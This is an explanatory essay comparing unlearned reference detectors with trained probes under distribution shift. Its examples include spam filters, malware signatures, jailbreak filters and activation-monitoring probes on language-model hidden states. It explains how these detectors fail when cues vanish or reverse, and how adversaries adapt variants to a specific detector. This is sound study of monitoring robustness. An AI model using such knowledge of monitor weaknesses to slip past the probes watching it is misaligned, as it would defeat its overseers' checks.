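# Do unlearned reference detectors resist distribution shift better than trained probes?

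## Two kinds of detector, and the ways their data can change

A detector is a program that decides whether an item belongs to a particular class, usually an unwanted one. Spam filters and antivirus scanners are familiar examples. Newer detectors look for text written by a language model, prompts meant to make a chatbot break its rules, or warning signs in a model's internal computations. Nearly all detectors have a scoring rule, which gives each item a number, and a threshold. The detector raises an alarm if the number reaches the threshold.

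A reference detector computes its score by comparing the item with something fixed in advance, such as a stored pattern, a set of stored examples or a statistic. It is unlearned if it has no weights fitted to labelled examples, which are items somebody has already marked as belonging to the class or not. A trained classifier computes its score from weights fitted to such examples. A common view is that unlearned detectors cope better when the data change, because they have no learned weights that could become outdated. This is plausible enough to test, but data can change in several quite different ways, and at least one of them does not change the usual measures of either kind of detector.

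### One message, three scores

Take an invented spam message: "Claim your free prize today".

The simplest detector for it is a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in text. For example, `free (prize|gift)` matches both "free prize" and "free gift". The message contains a match, so it scores 1; a message without one scores 0, and the threshold is 1. A stored pattern of a known bad item, such as this expression or the hash of an infected file, is called a signature. The expression's score depends entirely on its author's judgement that the phrase is suspicious.

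A nearest-stored-example rule stores a few known spam messages and measures how similar the new message is to the closest one. Suppose it stores "Collect your free prize today" and "Your account needs a free upgrade", and measures similarity as the number of words two messages share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The new message shares four of six distinct words with the first stored message, which gives 0.67, and two of nine with the second, which gives 0.22. The rule uses the higher score, so with a threshold of 0.5 it classifies the message as spam.

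A linear probe works on a language model's hidden states. The model breaks a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, and that list is the token's hidden state at that layer. Real hidden states often run to thousands of numbers. Pretend that this one has three, and that the last token of the message gets h = (2, −1, 0.5). The probe consists of a weight for each position, say w = (1.5, 0.5, −1), and a constant, b = −1. Its score is

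w·h + b = (1.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) + (−1 × 0.5) − 1 = 1,

which is above a threshold of 0, so the probe also raises an alarm.

To train the weights, somebody collects messages marked as spam or legitimate, runs them through the language model and records the hidden states. An algorithm such as logistic regression then adjusts w and b until the spam scores high and the legitimate mail scores low. Training doesn't change the language model. The difference-of-means detector needs less computation, since it sets w to the average hidden state of the spam minus that of the legitimate mail. Linear scores like these are much older than language models. *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* (Martins da Cruz and Cormack, 2009) used a logistic regression filter whose inputs were four-character strings from the first 3,500 characters of each email.

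If the message is reworded as "Claim your complimentary prize today", the regular expression finds no match and gives 0. The nearest stored example now shares three words out of seven, or 0.43, which is below the threshold, so both unlearned detectors miss the message. The probe gets a new hidden state, which can't be predicted on paper. If the model represents "free" and "complimentary" in much the same way, the probe's score will hardly change. One invented sentence can't establish which kind of detector is more robust, but it shows that an unlearned detector can fail when a word is replaced by a synonym.

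### Measuring a detector

Accuracy, the share of items a detector gets right, is a poor measure when one class is rare. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ten files, eight harmless and two malicious. A detector that labels every file harmless is 80% accurate but misses both malicious files.

Two other measures avoid this. Suppose a detector has scored five spam messages and five legitimate ones, in this order:

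| Score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | spam | spam | spam | legit | spam | legit | legit | spam | legit | legit |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item, here a spam message, scores above a randomly chosen negative one. With five spam and five legitimate messages, there are 25 pairs. The top three spam messages each score above all five legitimate ones, the spam at 0.50 scores above four, and the spam at 0.20 scores above two. The spam message therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Chance performance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC needs no threshold because it depends only on the ranking. Martins da Cruz and Cormack preferred it for that reason, though they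 reported it as 1 − AUROC. They put typical values of 1 − AUROC for spam filters of their day below 0.1%.

To use a detector, people need to set a threshold, and they usually choose it by how many false alarms they can tolerate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the detector catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that set it off. In the table, a threshold of 0.65 catches three of the five spam messages with no false alarms, so the TPR is 60% at an FPR of 0%. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 catches one more spam message but adds one false alarm, so the TPR is 80% at an FPR of 20%. With only five negatives, the FPR can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. Reporting a TPR at an FPR of 1% requires at least a hundred negatives, and in practice many more, because with a hundred the result depends on a single item.

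The low-FPR end matters because the two mistakes are rarely equally serious. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, notes that missing a spam message is a slight irritation, but losing a legitimate one can be critical. A data-mining contest that year capped the false positive rate at 1%, though Fawcett says its organisers never justified the figure. Much later work still uses 1%, more by convention than because of any finding.

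### What can change

Write x for whatever the detector takes as input and y for the true class. The data then follow a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting each combination of input and class. It splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y).

Here P(x) describes which inputs turn up, P(y) how common each class is, P(y|x) how likely each class is given the input, and P(x|y) what the members of each class look like. A distribution shift is a difference in the joint distribution P(x, y) between the data used to build or tune a detector and the data it is then used on. A shift that develops over time is usually called concept drift. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines concept drift as a change in the joint distribution between two points in time.

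Their survey illustrates the kinds of change with a reader who wants news about houses but not about holiday homes. A new editor may change the writing style while the same subjects stay relevant. A crisis may bring more articles about houses, which changes only the proportion of articles on each subject. Or the reader may buy a house and start planning a holiday, so that articles about houses become irrelevant and those about holiday homes become relevant.

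The new editor's arrival is close to covariate shift, which *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines strictly as a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. This means the right answer for any given input does not change. A trained classifier can still lose accuracy, because its weights were fitted to the training examples and may be badly wrong for inputs where those examples were sparse. A reference detector can also lose accuracy if the new inputs resemble nothing in its store.

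A pure change in class frequencies alters P(y) but not P(x|y). Class frequencies change constantly in email. Fawcett cites one user's mail in which the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month, and Martins da Cruz and Cormack's data contain an abrupt drop in spam when McColo, a hosting company that spammers relied on, went offline. Such a change does not affect AUROC, TPR or FPR, which depend only on what the members of each class look like, but it does change the proportion of alarms that are correct. Suppose a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% checks 10,000 messages. If 3,200 are spam, it raises 2,880 correct alarms and 68 false ones. If only 10 are spam, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. The same is true whether the detector is a regular expression or a probe, so this kind of shift favours neither.

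The reader who buys a house is an example of real concept drift because P(y|x) itself changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines "pure class drift" as a change in P(y|x) without a change in P(x), which could not be detected by monitoring only the inputs.

P(y|x) can also differ because of how the training set was put together. Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained their filter on recent spam and progressively older legitimate mail. Its error on legitimate mail rose sharply while its error on spam vanished. The email headers contained many small signs of age, such as server names and daylight-saving offsets. A recent-looking header nearly always meant spam in the training set but not in live mail, so the weights the filter had fitted to these signs were wrong outside the training data. Once they removed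 the signs, the problem largely went away.

### Is the drift in spam and malware only "virtual"?

Gama and colleagues use "virtual drift" to mean a change in P(x) that leaves P(y|x) unchanged. In *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012) put spam and malware in this category because the data vary while the concept stays the same. Spammers sell different things each season, for example, but unsolicited advertising is still spam. If they are right, this seems to favour reference detectors, because old examples keep their labels under virtual drift. For the same reason, *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) warns against the usual remedy of resetting a classifier and retraining it from scratch.

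One reason to doubt the argument is that "virtual" has no settled meaning. Singh and colleagues themselves later define virtual drift as a change in P(x|y), and real drift as any observable change in P(y|x). By Bayes' theorem, P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y) / P(x), so new-looking spam will usually count as both virtual and real drift.

A more serious problem is that detectors work on words, bytes or hidden states, not on the concept of spam. Fawcett observes that words like "nigeria" and "assistance" were not strong predictors of spam before the "Nigerian money" scam. Suppose that ten messages a month contained "nigeria" and two of them were spam. If the scam adds ninety more spam messages containing the word, the probability of spam given "nigeria" rises from 20% to 92%, although no message's label has changed. The drift is virtual for a person reading whole messages but real for a detector that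 uses single words, so a weight fitted to "nigeria" before the scam is out of date. A rule that someone wrote by hand during the scam also becomes outdated once the scam fades. Gama and colleagues trace the term "virtual drift" to work from 1993 that used it for roughly this situation, where an incomplete representation of the data causes the apparent change.

Sometimes the concept itself changes. A person who welcomed a shop's newsletter last year may consider it junk this year, and a stored example of that newsletter is then wrong whichever folder it is in.

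### Change that nobody aimed at the detector, and change that somebody did

Much drift is unrelated to detection. In April 2003, spammers sent a wave of emails offering playing cards that showed Iraq's most wanted men, but they soon stopped. Fawcett found that few of the words peculiar to that campaign kept much predictive power. Singh and colleagues give the example of malware authors switching compilers, which changes a program's bytes but not its malicious source code.

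An adaptive adversary is an opponent who changes behaviour in response to the detector. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, say the resulting drift is distinctive because only the malicious class changes, the change depends on which detector is in use, and its purpose is to make that detector fail. They describe an attack that needs no inside knowledge, in which the attacker submits variants of a message, notes which ones the detector accepts as legitimate, and combines those into a new batch. The attack does not require the detector to have fitted weights. Spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" to evade plain word matching, and filter designers responded by stripping the stray punctuation before matching.

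The two kinds of change are not always distinct. Malware authors use tools that re-encrypt each copy of a program with a new key, which is meant to defeat detectors in general and requires no knowledge of any particular one. Paraphrasing can be innocent or adversarial, and it may be impossible to tell which from the text alone. The two kinds of change can also compound each other. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) found that Android malware classifiers became less robust to deliberate tampering as the gap between their training and test data grew.

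Sethi and Kantardzic's point that the drift depends on the detector complicates comparisons. If a tester writes messages to evade a probe and then runs them through a regular expression, the regular expression may look robust only because nobody tried to evade it. A fair test lets the adversary attack each detector separately.

The claim is that an unlearned reference detector loses less AUROC, and less TPR at the same fixed FPR, than a trained classifier for the same task when both are applied to data with a different P(x, y) from the data they were built or tuned on. This covers both natural shifts and shifts caused by an adversary.

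## What makes a detector unlearned

Almost every working detector depends on data somewhere, including the ones that people call unlearned. Five parts can depend on it:

1. The representation is the form in which an item reaches the scoring rule, such as raw bytes, words or a hidden state.
2. The stored reference is whatever the detector keeps for comparison, such as a phrase, a file hash or a folder of old spam.
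3. The direction or rule turns the representation into a score. In a linear probe it is the weight vector w, and in a nearest-example detector it is the formula for similarity.
4. The threshold decides which scores raise an alarm.
5. The choice of this detector over its rivals often depends on data too, because developers try several on labelled examples and keep the best.

The kind of data matters as well. A language model learns from huge amounts of text that nobody has labelled as spam or legitimate. A score built on the model can therefore depend heavily on data without using any labelled examples of what it is meant to detect.

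### From an exact hash to a fine-tuned classifier

The table lists eight detectors roughly in order of how much they depend on labelled examples. "Labels" marks a part that depends on labelled examples, and "other data" marks one that depends only on data nobody labelled for the task. The fifth part has no column because a developer can pick any of these detectors by comparing it with others on labelled data.

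| Detector | Representation | Stored reference | Direction or rule | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | fixed | labels | fixed | fixed |
| Hand-written rule | fixed | author's judgement | fixed | fixed |
| Rule that a language model refines on examples | fixed | labels | fixed | fixed |
| Sequence probability | other data | none | fixed | labels |
| Nearest example in a learned embedding | other data | labels | fixed | labels |
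| Difference of means | other data | labels | labels | labels |
| Logistic regression on hidden states | other data | none | labels | labels |
| Fine-tuned classifier | labels | none | labels | labels |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, and changing one byte almost always changes the fingerprint. The only part of a hash-based detector that depends on data is its list of hashes, which grows whenever somebody judges a file malicious. A hand-written rule such as `free (prize|gift)` needs no dataset, although its author presumably based it on spam they had read.

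A rule that a language model refines is less simple than it looks in the table. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) built filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. For one filter, a language model wrote regular expressions and repeatedly revised them to catch more example jailbreaks while blocking fewer harmless prompts. The examples included generated variants, from 1,000 generation attempts per attack strategy. The researchers used the same pool of examples to train a logistic regression and a fine-tuned classifier. The regular expressions have no weights, but they depend on labelled examples as much as the two trained filters do.

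Another kind of score uses a fixed formula to combine the probabilities that a pretrained language model assigns to each token given the text before it. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) divides a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model by the value expected for a machine's own continuation, and it flags texts scoring below 0.901. The developer still has to choose a pair of models and a threshold. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, score each token twice with one model, once given all the preceding text and once given only the last k tokens. They then compare the gain in log probability from the longer context with the gain the model predicts. They call the method zero-shot, meaning they trained no classifier for the task. But they picked k = 1 from four candidates because it gave the best AUROC on labelled development texts, and they used the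 same texts to set a threshold.

Even the direction of such a score is an assumption that can be wrong. Tang and colleagues decided in advance that a higher score would mean machine-written. With that rule, plain log probability under Falcon-7B had an AUROC of 0.78 on texts from the generator GPT-OSS-120B but 0.03 on texts from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. An AUROC of 0.03 means the score separated human from machine-written texts almost perfectly, but in the wrong order. Anyone with a few labelled texts from GPT-OSS-20B would have known to reverse the sign.

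An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model gives to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A nearest-example detector that compares embeddings might well recognise "Claim your complimentary prize today", which the word-counting version missed. If it does, it succeeds because of the embedding model's training. Unlike logistic regression, fine-tuning changes the language model itself, so labels affect the representation as well.

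### Difference of means, the hard case

Researchers disagree about what to call the difference-of-means detector. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) calls it "training-free" and contrasts it with "trained" probes. Marks and Tegmark (2023) call it "optimization-free" in *The Geometry of Truth*. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) say in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* that it has "no learned weights". But *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes the same detector as "fitted to 1,600 sentences".

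Write μ1 and μ0 for the average hidden states of the positive and negative examples, so that w = μ1 − μ0. A common threshold is the score of the point halfway between the averages, and with that threshold the detector simply asks which average is closer:

‖h − μ0‖² − ‖h − μ1‖² = 2(μ1 − μ0)·h − (‖μ1‖² − ‖μ0‖²).

If the spam average is (2, 0, 0) and the legitimate average is (0, 0, 1), the squared distances from the earlier hidden state h = (2, −1, 0.5) are 1.25 to the spam average and 5.25 to the legitimate one, a difference of 4. The right-hand side gives 2 × 3.5 − 3, also 4. Whether a detector "has weights" can therefore depend on how it is written, since the same detector can be described as two stored references or as a weight vector with an offset. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) describes the same equivalence for classifiers that compare an input with stored class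 averages.

Linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, adds one ingredient. Suppose that the hidden states of each class follow a normal distribution, with different averages but the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each position varies and how the positions vary together. The log of the ratio between the two densities at h is

−½(h − μ1)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ1) + ½(h − μ0)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ0).

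The terms that are quadratic in h cancel, because both classes share Σ. What remains is (μ1 − μ0)ᵀΣ⁻¹h plus a constant, so the best direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ1 − μ0).

If Σ = σ²I, meaning that every position varies equally and independently, Σ⁻¹ only divides by σ², so the direction and the ranking are the same as for difference of means. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) says that the two directions coincide only in this case, but they also coincide when μ1 − μ0 is an eigenvector of Σ, a direction that Σ scales without turning.

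A small example shows the effect of Σ. Let μ0 = (0, 0) and μ1 = (2, 2), and let the two positions be uncorrelated, with variance 4 in the first and 1 in the second. Difference of means gives w = (2, 2), which weights both positions equally. Discriminant analysis gives w = (0.5, 2), which gives more weight to the less noisy position. For normal distributions, the AUROC is about 0.90 with difference of means and about 0.94 with discriminant analysis.

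Lee and colleagues point out that Σ is far from a multiple of the identity in real hidden states, which in their models have about 4,000 positions. Estimating Σ also takes a lot of data, since a covariance matrix of that size has about eight million distinct entries, while the two averages together have only 8,000. Difference of means leaves out all those entries. Marks and Tegmark use the version with Σ⁻¹ when they test on data like the training data, and drop Σ when they test on a different dataset.

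Difference of means is sometimes called training-free, but methods that everyone calls trained can find the same direction or a closely related one. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with infinite data, logistic regression finds the difference of means multiplied by the inverse covariance, Σ⁻¹(μ1 − μ0), if the classes are normally distributed with a shared covariance. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) covers the support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. It proves that the machine's direction is exactly the difference of means if the classes are the same size and the penalty for errors is small enough.

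Mishra and colleagues' detector is, for practical purposes, learned, because labels helped determine every part except the underlying language model. They computed the class averages from 400 medical exam facts, each with a right and a wrong answer, and put the threshold midway between the projected averages. They used the layer on which a logistic regression probe had done best on labelled data. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) involves even more fitting, since it fits the offset b by logistic regression after computing the difference of means. No optimiser adjusted w, but ordinary least-squares regression also has an exact formula and is still considered a trained method.

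A direction can come much closer to being unlearned. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested a method that takes the differences between the hidden states of pairs of examples, without using their labels, and finds the direction along which those differences vary most. This doesn't determine which end of the direction corresponds to "violent" and which to "harmless", so they used the labels to choose the sign, which is a single bit of information. They had also used labels to balance the two classes in the training set.

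### A rule chosen from a thousand, and a threshold reset every week

Suppose somebody writes a thousand spam rules, tests them all on 100 labelled messages, half of them spam, and keeps the best. That rule has no weights, but if every rule were useless, with an independent 50% chance of being right about each message, the best would still get about 66 right by luck. On new mail it would be right only half the time. With 10,000 labelled messages, the best rule would score only about 52%, so luck inflates the best score less as the test set grows.

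A larger set does not help if the data are misleading. In Martins da Cruz and Cormack's mixture of recent spam and old legitimate mail, a rule that flagged recent-looking headers would have beaten most sensible rivals, and adding more mail of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. Selecting a rule can therefore pick up the same false clue as fitting weights, but it has less room to do so. Choosing one rule from a thousand uses about ten bits of information from the labels, and Tang and colleagues' choice among four values of k used at most two, while a probe with thousands of weights can take in far more.

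Suppose a rule's score never changes, but its owner resets the threshold every Monday so that exactly 1% of the previous week's legitimate mail sets it off. This requires no examples of spam and can restore the intended false alarm rate. But it doesn't change the ranking, and so the AUROC, which means it can't help if the score has become worse at separating spam from legitimate mail.

Thresholds need this attention even when the score is fixed. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) warns that a threshold set for 1% false alarms on passages of 200 tokens can give a very different rate on passages of 20. Tang and colleagues set their detector's threshold to target 5% false alarms on one benchmark, and it gave 6.95% on another.

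*NormDetect* (2026) distinguishes between moving a threshold and changing the score it is applied to. The distinction is clear for a single threshold but less so for several. Using a separate threshold for each range of text lengths is equivalent to subtracting each range's threshold from its scores and using zero as the threshold for all of them. This subtraction can change how a short text ranks against a long one. With enough ranges, the thresholds amount to a small fitted model. Resetting the thresholds weekly also adds new information, so a fair comparison has to give the trained classifier the same reset.

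A detector is unlearned if it has no weights fitted to labelled examples of the thing to be detected. Fitting here includes calculating weights by an exact formula, so difference of means is a trained classifier, though it fits less than logistic regression does. Comparing difference of means with logistic regression therefore tests whether fitting less helps, which is a weaker claim than that fitting nothing helps. Storing labelled examples unchanged does not count as fitting, and neither does choosing a rule or a threshold. A nearest-example detector is therefore unlearned, even though with one stored example per class and ordinary distance it is the same detector as difference of means. The rule chosen from a thousand is also unlearned, as are Peng and colleagues' regular expressions, but both could still have become outdated because labels shaped them.

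### References to bad items and references to normal ones

A stored reference can describe the thing to be detected or its absence. A spam filter might keep old spam and flag whatever resembles it, or keep the user's legitimate mail and flag whatever doesn't resemble that. Both can be unlearned, but the first tends to miss new kinds of spam, while the second tends to flag new kinds of legitimate mail.

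*Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes both kinds in computer security. Its example of a known-bad reference is a signature for an email attachment called "freepics.exe". If the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe", the signature no longer matches. Detectors that use known-bad references tend to miss new or disguised items. They can also raise false alarms, for instance when a real shop offers a free gift, but only on items that resemble a stored reference.

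A known-normal reference might be a profile of a network's usual traffic. It can catch a new attack if the attack looks unusual. Its typical mistake is the false alarm. Scarfone and Mell describe a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job didn't run while the system was building its profile, it will probably set off an alarm when it next runs. They also describe profiles that software vendors write from the published standards for network protocols. These profiles need no record of past traffic, but they raise false alarms because many products don't follow the standards exactly.

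The two kinds are therefore exposed to different shifts. New forms of spam lower the TPR of a filter that stores old spam. If a user changes jobs and starts getting unfamiliar but legitimate mail, the FPR of a filter that stores normal mail rises. Difference of means keeps an average of each class, so a change in either class can make its reference outdated.

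## The argument that fewer fitted weights survive change

The usual case for unlearned detectors rests on where a detector's cues come from. A cue is any measurable feature that differs, on average, between the two classes, such as a suspicious word or a direction in a hidden state. If the source is the data that developers build a detector on, and the target is the data it meets later, the argument runs as follows:

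1. Training gives weight to any cue that separates the classes in the source.
2. Some of those cues do not separate the classes in the target.
3. An unlearned detector's cue did not come from training.
4. An unlearned detector therefore loses less when the data change.

Good evidence supports the first two steps, and the third is close to true by definition. But the conclusion also assumes that the fixed cue lasts longer than the cues a trained classifier relies on. This may not hold, since a cue from outside the training data can still be a poor one.

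### A filter with two cues

Suppose a spam filter measures two cues in each message. Cue 1 is how insistent the request for money is. Cue 2 is how recent the headers look. Recent headers marked spam in Martins da Cruz and Cormack's mixture of new spam and old legitimate mail, but not in live mail. Within each class, the cues are independent and normally distributed. Cue 1 is noisy, with a variance of 4, and averages 2 units higher in spam. Cue 2 is much less noisy, with a variance of 0.25, and averages 1 unit higher in spam. The difference between the class means is therefore δ = (2, 1), and the covariance matrix Σ is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25.

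For a linear score with weights w, the class averages differ by w·δ, and the variance within each class is wᵀΣw. The gap in standard deviations is

d = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw).

If somebody draws one spam message and one legitimate message at random, the difference between their scores has average w·δ and variance 2wᵀΣw. The spam message therefore scores higher with probability

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A fixed rule that uses only cue 1, with w = (1, 0), has d = 2/√4 = 1 and an AUROC of 0.760. Linear discriminant analysis gives w = Σ⁻¹δ = (0.5, 4), so d = 5/√5 ≈ 2.24 and the AUROC is 0.943.

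The table adds three other sets of weights and three possible changes in the target. A cue vanishes when its gap falls to zero and reverses when its gap changes sign. The variances stay the same throughout.

| Weights | Source | Cue 2 vanishes | Cue 2 reverses | Cue 1 vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue 1 only, (1, 0) | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.500 |
| Cue 2 only, (0, 1) | 0.921 | 0.500 | 0.079 | 0.921 |
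| Equal weights after scaling, (0.5, 2) | 0.933 | 0.691 | 0.309 | 0.841 |
| Difference of means, (2, 1) | 0.810 | 0.759 | 0.701 | 0.570 |
| Discriminant analysis, (0.5, 4) | 0.943 | 0.624 | 0.171 | 0.897 |

If recent headers stop marking spam, the fixed rule on cue 1 still scores 0.760, while discriminant analysis falls to 0.624. If recent headers start to mark legitimate mail, discriminant analysis does far worse than chance. The argument implies this outcome. But if spammers instead stop asking for money, the fixed rule drops to chance and discriminant analysis declines only slightly.

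Difference of means falls in between because it gives the noisy cue twice the weight of the clean one. This weighting doesn't depend on whether a cue is lasting or accidental, so it helps when the clean cue fails but lowers AUROC by 0.24 when the noisy cue fails.

Cues can also weaken without disappearing. Discriminant analysis outperforms the fixed rule on cue 1 until cue 2 has lost about 69% of its gap. When cue 2 has lost half its gap, discriminant analysis has dropped from 0.943 to 0.829, but it still outperforms the fixed rule, whose performance has not changed.

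These numbers show only that each outcome is possible. Stine (2006) warns in *Comment* that it is easy to construct examples that support any argument. Which row does best in practice depends on which cues fail, and that is an empirical question.

### Cues that training picks up

To define a cue that fails, *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but during deployment it carries no such information. A predictor that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut.

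A cue is spurious under this definition only relative to a particular source and target. Recent headers are spurious when cue 2 vanishes, and asking for money is spurious when cue 1 does. The definition also leaves out cues that reverse, since they still carry information in the target, even though reversal hurts a detector with fixed weights more than vanishing does.

Some theoretical work supports the claim that training favours shortcuts. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a neural network learning a task in which the answer depends on whether two inputs differ, but an easier, spurious feature also predicts the answer in the training data. As training continues, the spurious feature eventually suppresses the real signal. When the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, the spurious feature always dominates. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation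 for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists shortcuts found in real models, including image textures, backgrounds, rare words and rules of thumb in medical data.

Still, "any cue that separates the classes" is too strong. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) notes that it remains unclear which correlations a network captures during training. The cues a probe uses also depend on the data the developer chooses. If the developer pools two equally large collections of mail, and recent headers mark spam in one but legitimate mail in the other, the average difference between spam and legitimate mail on that cue is zero, so both difference of means and discriminant analysis ignore it. Labelled data can therefore expose a bad cue as well as introduce one, and someone who writes a rule without looking at labelled data doesn't have that check.

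A cue can also survive a change in the data. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes work by Davis and colleagues, who used records from 2003 to build models that predict kidney injury in hospital patients, then tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. Over that time the patients grew older, their medication changed and the injury became rarer. The AUROC stayed at around 0.75, but calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, deteriorated as the models increasingly overestimated the risk. This happened to logistic regression, the simplest method, as well as to random forests and neural networks. A detector facing this kind of drift needs a new threshold but can keep the same score.

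When a deep network fails on new data, the cause may be its last layer of weights rather than the features beneath it. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022), researchers trained networks in the ordinary way, froze the features, and fitted a logistic regression on top using labels from the target. They call this cheating because a real developer would not have those labels. The result beat the best existing methods by about 10–15%. The features therefore already contained cues that worked in the target, but training on the source had weighted them badly.

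A linear probe consists of such a last layer, so this is good evidence for the first half of the argument. It is weaker evidence for the conclusion, because fitting the weights with better information fixed the problem. *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (2022) also suggests that learning less is the wrong approach, since it found that networks do better on unfamiliar data when their internal features are richer and more diverse than a single training run produces.

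### Cues that people choose

The classic evidence for leaving weights unfitted comes from psychology. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) calls a linear model "proper" if its weights are chosen to fit the data as well as possible, as in regression, and "improper" if they are set some other way. In the simplest improper model, a person decides whether each variable should count for or against, and the variables are then scaled to the same spread and added with equal weights.

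Dawes compared equal weights with regression weights tested on cases not used to fit them. The last two columns give the correlation between prediction and outcome.

| What the model predicted | People | Variables | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois students' grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students' later ratings by faculty | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

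Equal weights did better than regression weights on the two small samples and clearly worse on the large one. Regression weights are unstable when there are few cases, and according to Dawes, they start to outperform equal weights at 15 to 20 cases per variable. The Illinois study had nine cases per variable, and the psychiatric study had 78.

Equal weights can do so well because weights some way from the best ones produce nearly the same ranking, which Dawes, following earlier work, calls a flat maximum. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. In the two-cue filter, equal weights likewise reach an AUROC of 0.933 in the source, against 0.943 for the best possible weights.

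Dawes was studying noise from small samples rather than distribution shift. The Oregon study fitted and tested the weights on students from the same group. More data of the same kind would fix the noise in the regression weights, but it would not fix a misleading cue such as recent headers. Dawes also limits the claim to changes that leave the signs of the weights correct. When cue 2 reverses, equal weights have the wrong sign on it, and the AUROC falls to 0.309.

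Dawes argues that experts are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it, and this does bear on shift. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded various features and then rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did. This supports using cues chosen by people, but not unfitted weights, since the weights came from the regression.

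Bento, Rebelo and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Handcrafted Features and Deep Neural Representations for Domain Generalization*, found something similar under real shifts. They recognised activities such as walking and sitting from phone and wearable accelerometer data, using either 192 features designed by engineers or features learned by a neural network. The learned features did better when the test data resembled the training data, but the designed features did better as the two grew more different. Both approaches used a trained classifier on top, so the designed features' advantage under larger shifts came from how the researchers obtained the features and did not require a detector without fitted weights.

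The most convincing reason to expect a hand-picked cue to last is that someone picked it for that purpose. Gayler (2006), in *Comment*, describes this practice in credit scoring, where lenders predict which borrowers will default. A model may be built on data that are three years old by the time it goes into use, and it may then stay in use for three more. Modellers therefore try to anticipate which relationships will change. They are reluctant to include a combination of variables found by automated search unless they have some reason to think it reflects a stable mechanism.

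Many unlearned detectors have no such reasoning behind them. Someone who writes a rule during a spam campaign may choose the same accidental feature that a training algorithm would. In the two-cue filter, a fixed rule on recent headers loses 0.421 of AUROC when that cue vanishes, while discriminant analysis loses 0.319 because it gives some weight to the other cue. So an unlearned detector can lose more than a trained one by relying on the kind of shortcut that the argument attributes to training.

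### Hand's borrowers and the replies

*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) comes closest in this older literature to testing the conclusion directly. Hand first argues that more elaborate methods bring diminishing returns. On ten standard datasets, he compared linear discriminant analysis with the best result he could find in the literature. Discriminant analysis achieved at least 85% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. More elaborate methods gain the remainder by modelling finer details of the source, and Hand expects those details to change sooner than the broad features do.

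To illustrate, he used records of 24-month personal loans that a major UK bank made between 1993 and 1997. He took every second customer from the first 5,000 and fitted two models to them, a linear discriminant and a decision tree, which sorts customers by a series of questions. He then tested both on other customers, up to the 60,000th. The tree's errors were less costly at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank had to wait two years to find out which borrowers repaid, so that customer is roughly the first to whom it could have applied either model.

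Hand's example supports the idea that more finely fitted models degrade faster, but it does not show that the simpler model ended up performing better. Both models had weights or rules fitted to labels, and neither was compared with a hand-written rule.

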